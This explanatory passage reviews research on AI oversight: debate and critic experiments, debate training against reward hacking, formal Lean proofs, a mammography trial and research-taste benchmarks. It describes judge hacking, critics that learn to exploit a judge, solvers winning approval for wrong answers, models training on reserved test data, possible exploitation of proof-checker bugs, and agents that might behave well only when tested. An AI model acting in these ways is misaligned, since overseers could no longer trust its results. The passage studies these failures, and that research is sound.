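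The 16-point gain looks larger because the group started below 50%. With about 90 people in that group, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. It is nine points higher than the final accuracy for consultancy, but with groups of this size that difference could also be chance. The results are therefore better evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges. Carro and colleagues also did not have experts in each field check the statements they wrote, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

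People's confidence after a debate helped to predict whether their answers were right. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. People were that confident in only 27.6% of their answers. Developers could use only the confident answers as labels, but they would lose most of the questions.

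AI judges had mixed results. The table covers judges that the researchers had not given any particular belief.

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of these judges probably had the relevant facts already, so a debate gave them little new information and gave the debater arguing for the false answer a chance to persuade them to abandon a correct one.

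The researchers also instructed some AI judges to start from a true or false belief. Debate strengthened whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 started with, raising its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowering it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate raised accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% when the starting belief was false. The researchers told the judges both to hold the belief and to revise it for good reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions.

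### When a critic helps a weaker model

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a condition that predicts when debate will work. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in grids, both of which software can grade. A strong model proposed a solution and defended it. A second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The consultancy version had no critic, but the proposer still chose its own answer. The judge could see the full problem in both versions.

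They scored the judges with an F1 measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. They also read samples of the judges' written verdicts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own check, consultancy | Judge did its own check, debate |
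|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the last two, it was no better, and the gains are too small to distinguish from zero. The judges in those two pairs also checked the solutions themselves less often when a critic was present, and tended to summarise what the critic had said instead.

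Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that debate helps only if the critic knows something that the judge does not and the judge verifies it. Five pairs are too few to establish this rule, and because both conditions failed together in the two unsuccessful pairs, we cannot tell from this experiment which matters more. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them was not enough, since that was true of the debater in every pair. The size of the gain also depends on how the judge's instructions are worded. In the first pair, it fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified them.

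Where debate worked, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Adding a second consultant to the programming tasks did not have this effect, so the benefit came from criticism and not just from more text.

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts. For these tasks, a single critic like CriticGPT would do nearly as well as a full debate. That is a practical advantage, but it also means the experiment gives little support to the theory of debate, in which a long exchange narrows a dispute to one small step.

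### Training with debate

A judging procedure that produces good verdicts can still fail once models are trained to win those verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, tested this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge's verdicts replace human ratings. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions and was not itself trained. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

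In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. If a share *r* of the judge's votes favoured the solution, the solver received *r* and the critic 1 − *r*. The table gives the highest accuracy each kind of training reached on new problems.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key, but this is only about two percentage points. The gap is measured from the accuracy of a model trained on the judge's verdicts, whereas weak-to-strong experiments usually measure it from the accuracy of the teacher itself. The judge, Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of these problems by itself, and even the model trained without a critic became more accurate than that.

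Accuracy after the peak matters more, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training. With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to win approval for wrong solutions. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps.

These results depended on word limits for the critic. Without one, its criticisms grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long responses. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers also had to cut the learning rate to a quarter and train the critic alongside the solver. Versions that kept the critic fixed or allowed the debate to end in a draw did no better than the judge alone.

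The critic's reward also gave it no reason to admit that a solution was right. In some versions, the researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did and raised minor objections instead. If a critic always objects, the judge can't treat an objection as evidence of an error and has to assess each one on its merits. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic learned this slowly, although it could learn to recognise correct solutions itself.

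Rebuttals were more useful here than in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, a rebuttal from the solver kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Rebuttals made no difference with the normal judge.

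The researchers also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as usual, apparently because solving the problems correctly was an easier way to win. This was a mild test, since a system's own goal might be harder to train away than an instruction.

### Judge hacking and juries

*Judge hacking* means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes judge hacking as the probable result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. The paper also discusses similar work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which debate training made the solver more accurate but the critic also learned to exploit the judge.

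Debate can make a judge's rare errors matter more. A debate with 20 two-way choices has about a million possible endings. Suppose the judge would give the wrong verdict on 0.1% of them, and so would be 99.9% accurate if debates ended at random. A dishonest debater only has to steer the debate to one of the roughly 1,000 endings that the judge gets wrong. The honest debater can resist, but may not know which claims this judge gets wrong. Carro and colleagues recount that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show that systematic errors by the judge can let dishonest debaters win, and argue that what matters is the judge's accuracy on the claims that a debater can reach.

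A debater that had practised against the same human judges thousands of times might learn which false claims they tend to accept. None of the average figures from the experiments measures this. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the debaters argued for statements the researchers had assigned and had not been trained against the judges.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a jury of varied judges could help, because a debater would have to find an error that most of them share. Results from Carro and colleagues offer some support, since weighted voting gave the highest accuracy of any procedure with human judges. However, the researchers calculated the voting result afterwards from individual answers and did not run a separate experiment.

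Discussing the question after the debate did not improve the groups' accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. When the researchers formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some starting from the true belief and some from the false one, and required them to agree, the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

The copies tended to follow the majority whether or not it was right. In panels that did not have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers three times as often as judges in the majority. Those who started from the true belief gave up a correct answer in 25.8% of cases, while those who started from the false one switched to the correct answer in 17.7%. This is evidence against the hope that truth has a natural advantage in an argument, at least among identical judges. In panels of different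 models with different assigned personalities, the pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%.

Increasing the panels from three judges to seven did not significantly change their final accuracy. Extra votes do not correct a mistake the judges share, and a debater who can fool one of several identical judges can probably fool them all.

### What happens as the gap grows

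The more capable debaters are relative to the judge, the more they can tell it, but the harder their claims are for it to check. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found a pattern consistent with this when nobody had hidden information. According to Carro and colleagues, debate in that study could lower accuracy both when the judge was the same model as the debaters and when it was much weaker.

The AI judges in the newer experiment roughly fit the same pattern. Debate helped GPT-5.2 but not the small open models, and it may have harmed Claude Sonnet 4, which was perhaps too close in ability to the debaters to learn from them. The human judges fit the pattern less well because they probably knew the least about the subjects but still benefited. Carro and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative because they did not directly vary the gap between judges and debaters.

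Engels and colleagues (2025) studied the gap more systematically by comparing debate with three other contests between an overseer and a stronger system: the deception game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a war game. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. Elasky and colleagues report that overseers succeeded most often in debate at a given gap, but their success rate fell in every contest as the overseen system became stronger.

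Developers could try to avoid large capability gaps through *nested oversight*, in which each system oversees one that is only slightly more capable, which then oversees the next. This replaces one difficult step with several easier ones, all of which have to succeed.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose the final system is 800 Elo points above the first overseer, and that the overseer's role in a debate gives it an advantage worth 400 points. On the Elo scale, the chance that oversight succeeds across a gap of *g* points is then

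1 / (1 + 10^((*g* − 400)/400)).

A single step across the whole 800-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 400 points, each succeeds half of the time, so both succeed 25% of the time if the outcomes are independent. Four steps of 200 points all succeed 33% of the time, but eight steps of 100 points all succeed only 27% of the time, because there are more chances to fail.

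## Checks that do not rest on a human verdict

Some disputes have an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A game has a winner, a tumour appears or does not, and a proof either follows the rules of logic or breaks one. Such an outcome can show that a model was right when people doubted it. A debate, by contrast, ends with a judge's decision, so its result can be no more reliable than the judge.

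### A surprising move in Go

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players usually avoided such a move so early in the game because it lets the opponent build territory underneath. The commentators on the English broadcast found it very strange, and one thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had first learned to predict human players' moves, and it estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a person would play this one. AlphaGo won the game, and won the match four games to one.

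If developers had graded moves by expert opinion, they would probably have marked AlphaGo's move 37 as an error. The program could learn the move because it had also trained by playing against itself, with a reward for winning.

The match was good evidence that AlphaGo was the stronger player, but the win is much weaker evidence that move 37 was good. The game lasted 211 moves, and AlphaGo could have won despite a mistake. Suppose it would win 80% of such games if the move was good and 70% if the move was slightly bad. After the win, someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should be only 53% confident that the move was good.

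A better test would be to replay the position many times, with move 37 in some games and the usual alternative in others. About 300 games with each move would normally be enough to tell an 80% chance of winning from a 70% chance. The result would still depend on the players, because a move that is good for a player who knows how to follow it up can be bad for one who does not.

Lee Sedol's only win against AlphaGo shows that both expert opinion and a game's result can mislead. Commentators praised his move 78 in the fourth game as brilliant, and AlphaGo replied badly and lost. Later analysis suggested that the right reply would have defeated the move, so it was probably unsound.

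### Cancers that appear after screening

Radiologists sometimes miss tumours on breast X-rays. If developers treated radiologists' opinions as ground truth, they would count an AI system's detection of such a tumour as a false alarm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that followed women after screening and counted *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one.

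The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI system sent each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
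| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% less common to 18% more common. The trial's main aim was to show that AI did not increase them by more than 20%, and it succeeded. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer) says AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, which these figures do not establish.

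There is better evidence that AI helped screening find a larger share of cancers (p = 0.031). Converting the rates into numbers of women shows where that improvement came from. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the group with AI and 52,872 in the group without, which works out to about 82 and 93 interval cancers respectively. Screening must therefore have found about 338 of 420 cancers with AI, and 262 of 355 without. The improvement came much more from the 76 extra cancers found at screening than from the 11 fewer that appeared later.

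Because the assignment was random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Apart from chance, the 65 extra cases in the AI group are probably cancers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed until after the trial. Some would have become dangerous and others might never have caused harm, but nobody can find out which because doctors treat the cancers they find. The improvement was in invasive cancers, not in cancers still confined to where they began. Confined cancers are more often harmless, so harmless findings are less likely to explain the whole improvement.

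These outcomes still depend partly on human judgement, since a pathologist has to recognise cancer in a tissue sample, but a tissue sample is much better evidence than an X-ray. The trial also compared two ways of working, and radiologists made the decisions in both, so it does not show who was right in any particular disagreement between a radiologist and the AI system.

### Proofs that software can check

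Long mathematical proofs can be very hard for people to check. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. Reviewers spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of it. Hales then led a project to write it as a *formal proof*, which software can check in full. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that such a proof must hold at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

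Lean is the most popular program among mathematicians for writing and checking formal proofs. For example, it can check a proof that the square of an even number is even. A number *n* is even if it equals 2*k* for some whole number *k*, so the proof must give a whole number that equals *n*² when doubled, in this case 2*k*². It must then derive *n*² = 2 × 2*k*² from *n* = 2*k*, using only axioms, definitions and formally proved theorems. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows the rules and that the steps lead to the stated claim. It rejects a proof with a missing step, even if a human reader finds the proof convincing.

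Formal proofs used to take too long to write for most purposes. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work and ran to 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √*x*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, with no written version that people could read. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct.

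The communities gave four reasons. The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent programs had confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

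Another trick would be to add the conclusion, or something that implies it, as an axiom. Sutherland (2026) ruled this out in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The separate checkers guard against bugs in the kernel. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked. Several checkers would not help if they all had the same flaw, just as several human judges cannot correct a mistake they share. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof reduce this risk because they come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if set theory is consistent.

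A human proof released on the same day had a different outcome. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in the proof.

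### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives the example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. The statement is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

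If a mistake makes a formal statement false, no correct checker would accept a proof of it, so the mistake would come to light. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the conditions in a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem accidentally require *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number satisfies them, and the theorem is true but worthless. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that an author can even redefine the natural numbers and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

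For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to check only a short statement and the definitions behind it, not the 17 million lines of proof. Formal proof is especially useful to a weaker judge because the judge's work need not grow with the length of the argument. Other theorems are harder to state. In Buzzard's example of an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the essential definitions alone take about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof exists, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

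Readers also need to check that the code covers the result they care about. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard's post on Xena discusses 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper presents a full proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper.

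Even when a formal proof proves the intended theorem, it may not follow the written argument. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The formal proof supports the theorem, but readers cannot rely on it to confirm each step of the written argument.

Proving a theorem does not establish its practical importance. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with formal proofs in Lean. This cryptography relies on hard problems about regular grids of points, and governments are adopting it to protect against future quantum computers. The main result is a quantum attack on some of these problems that is much faster than earlier attacks when the problems are very large. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography*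 (2026) notes that a formal proof does not necessarily match every published claim, and links to Anthropic's list of where they differ.

An attack that is faster in theory can be slower in practice. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(*n*/4) steps on a problem of size *n*, and a new one takes 2^((log₂ *n*)³). At *n* = 1,024, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one 2¹⁰⁰⁰. At *n* = 16,384, the old one takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ and the new one 2²⁷⁴⁴. A proof that the new attack is faster for large enough *n* would be correct, but irrelevant to anyone who uses the smaller size.

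Experts judged that Anthropic's attack is in a similar position. A group of cryptographers wrote in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that using the attack to break the current US standards would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. The group expects the attack to improve and recommends continuing the move to the new systems, at the highest security level each use allows. These recommendations rest on expert judgement about future attacks, and no proof in the papers could replace that judgement.

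A proof can also be certain without being understood. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranks three new AI-assisted proofs by how well people have digested them, and puts Alpöge's Riemann proof last. Torres says that versions of it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that answers without understanding are of limited use because people need understanding to work out what to ask. This is a good reason to keep studying the Riemann proof, but it does not cast doubt on the result. A model has been right about a question that no human judge could have settled by reading its argument.

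### Two measures of research judgement

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, and even a well-chosen experiment can fail. Two benchmarks from 2026 test how well models judge research, one against experts' opinions and the other against results.

The labels in TASTE, the set of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, are researchers' opinions. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. A pair of proposals entered the benchmark only if one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label.

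Baig and colleagues measured how often a label agreed with the two researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, which was 53% before and 49% afterwards. Among strongly confident judgements, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but with only about 70 comparisons at each stage, the rise could be due to chance.

The recorded discussions show why experts disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. In 23% they made different factual predictions, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21% they weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Experiments could settle many of the factual disputes, but they could not settle how much weight novelty should get.

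On the finished benchmark, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, while other researchers matched about 77%. The standard error for 92 pairs is about five percentage points, so Fable 5 scored only about two standard errors above guessing. The true uncertainty is larger because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. The other models' scores were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing.

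Some of Fable 5's disagreements with the researchers may reflect a different standard. Baig and colleagues report that it matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it matched only about 4 of the labels on the other 18 pairs, which is worse than guessing. In those 18, both proposals answered the same question, and models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers hid the question, the models' agreement with these labels rose by 17 percentage points.

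*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) grades models by their results on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested designs an experiment, a separate AI agent writes the code and runs it, and the model uses the results to design the next one. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one graphics chip. Software scores the final submission on data the model has not seen.

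The researchers also recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, and took the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. They then calculated a

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed,

with both times measured to the same score. If the expert took 20 hours to reach a score and the model took 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

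Claude Opus 5 was near chance on TASTE but about as efficient as the best experts on four of the TasteVal tasks, with a multiplier of 1.12 (0.64 to 1.85). These results do not conflict, because the benchmarks test different skills. On TASTE, a model chooses between written plans on safety without seeing any results, while TasteVal tests how well it learns from one experiment before designing the next.

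TASTE counts any disagreement between a model and the experts as the model's error, even when the model is right. But in TasteVal, a model can ignore what experts would advise, run its own experiment and earn a better score if the experiment works.

Carrying out the TASTE proposals to settle such disagreements would be expensive. The human-written proposals that inspired them were for four-month projects with one or two researchers and up to $15,000 of computing a month. At that rate, completing all 50 would take 200 months of project work and up to $3 million of computing. People would still have to judge which findings were more valuable.

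TasteVal avoids this problem by using only tasks with a clear score, which software can usually calculate in under ten minutes. It does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, but it suggests that some of the model's efficiency depends on clear feedback.

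Scoring by results also needs some human checking because, as with flawed unit tests, a submission can earn a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In TasteVal, the most common violation was training on data the rules reserved for checking progress. An AI auditor looked for such cases, and the researchers confirmed each one by hand before discarding it.

In another experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments that had already been run, along with earlier results from the same projects, and asked them to predict each experiment's score. A simple baseline is to guess that the score will be the same as last time. Recent models closed about half of the gap between that baseline's error and the smallest error that random variation would allow. Like TASTE, this tests a model's opinion of a written plan, but the correct answer comes from running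 the experiment rather than from an expert.

### Questions without a usable outcome

Some outcomes arrive too late to guide a decision. The mammography trial recruited its first women in 2021 and published its results on interval cancers in 2026. It would take longer to learn whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths. Researchers use interval cancers as an early sign, but they need other evidence that fewer interval cancers will mean fewer deaths. By the time such a trial ends, developers may have replaced the AI system it tested.

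Other outcomes are too dangerous to wait for. If a model says that a safety system will stop an AI agent from sabotaging a power grid, nobody should test the claim on a real grid. Developers can use simulations, but they would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. The simulations would also have to resemble real use, and an agent that could tell the difference might behave well only in the tests.

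Baig and colleagues say that TASTE relies on researchers' opinions partly because work on AI safety often requires forecasts about systems that do not exist yet, so there is no ground truth to compare the forecasts with. Whether a model is deceptive is also hard to settle by observation, because the answer depends on what the model believes and intends, and researchers have no agreed way to measure either.

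Some questions will never have an outcome to check an answer against. After a surgeon removes a tumour, nobody can observe how it would have developed if left alone. A randomised trial can estimate how many such tumours are harmless, but not whether a particular patient's tumour was. Outcomes also cannot settle questions of preference, such as how long residents should have to wait for a public service.

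Researchers can often test only part of a question. They can measure whether a safety technique works on today's models, but they can only predict whether it will work on much more capable ones. A series of correct predictions about new models would be some evidence that it will, unless the technique fails only once a model is capable enough to get around it.
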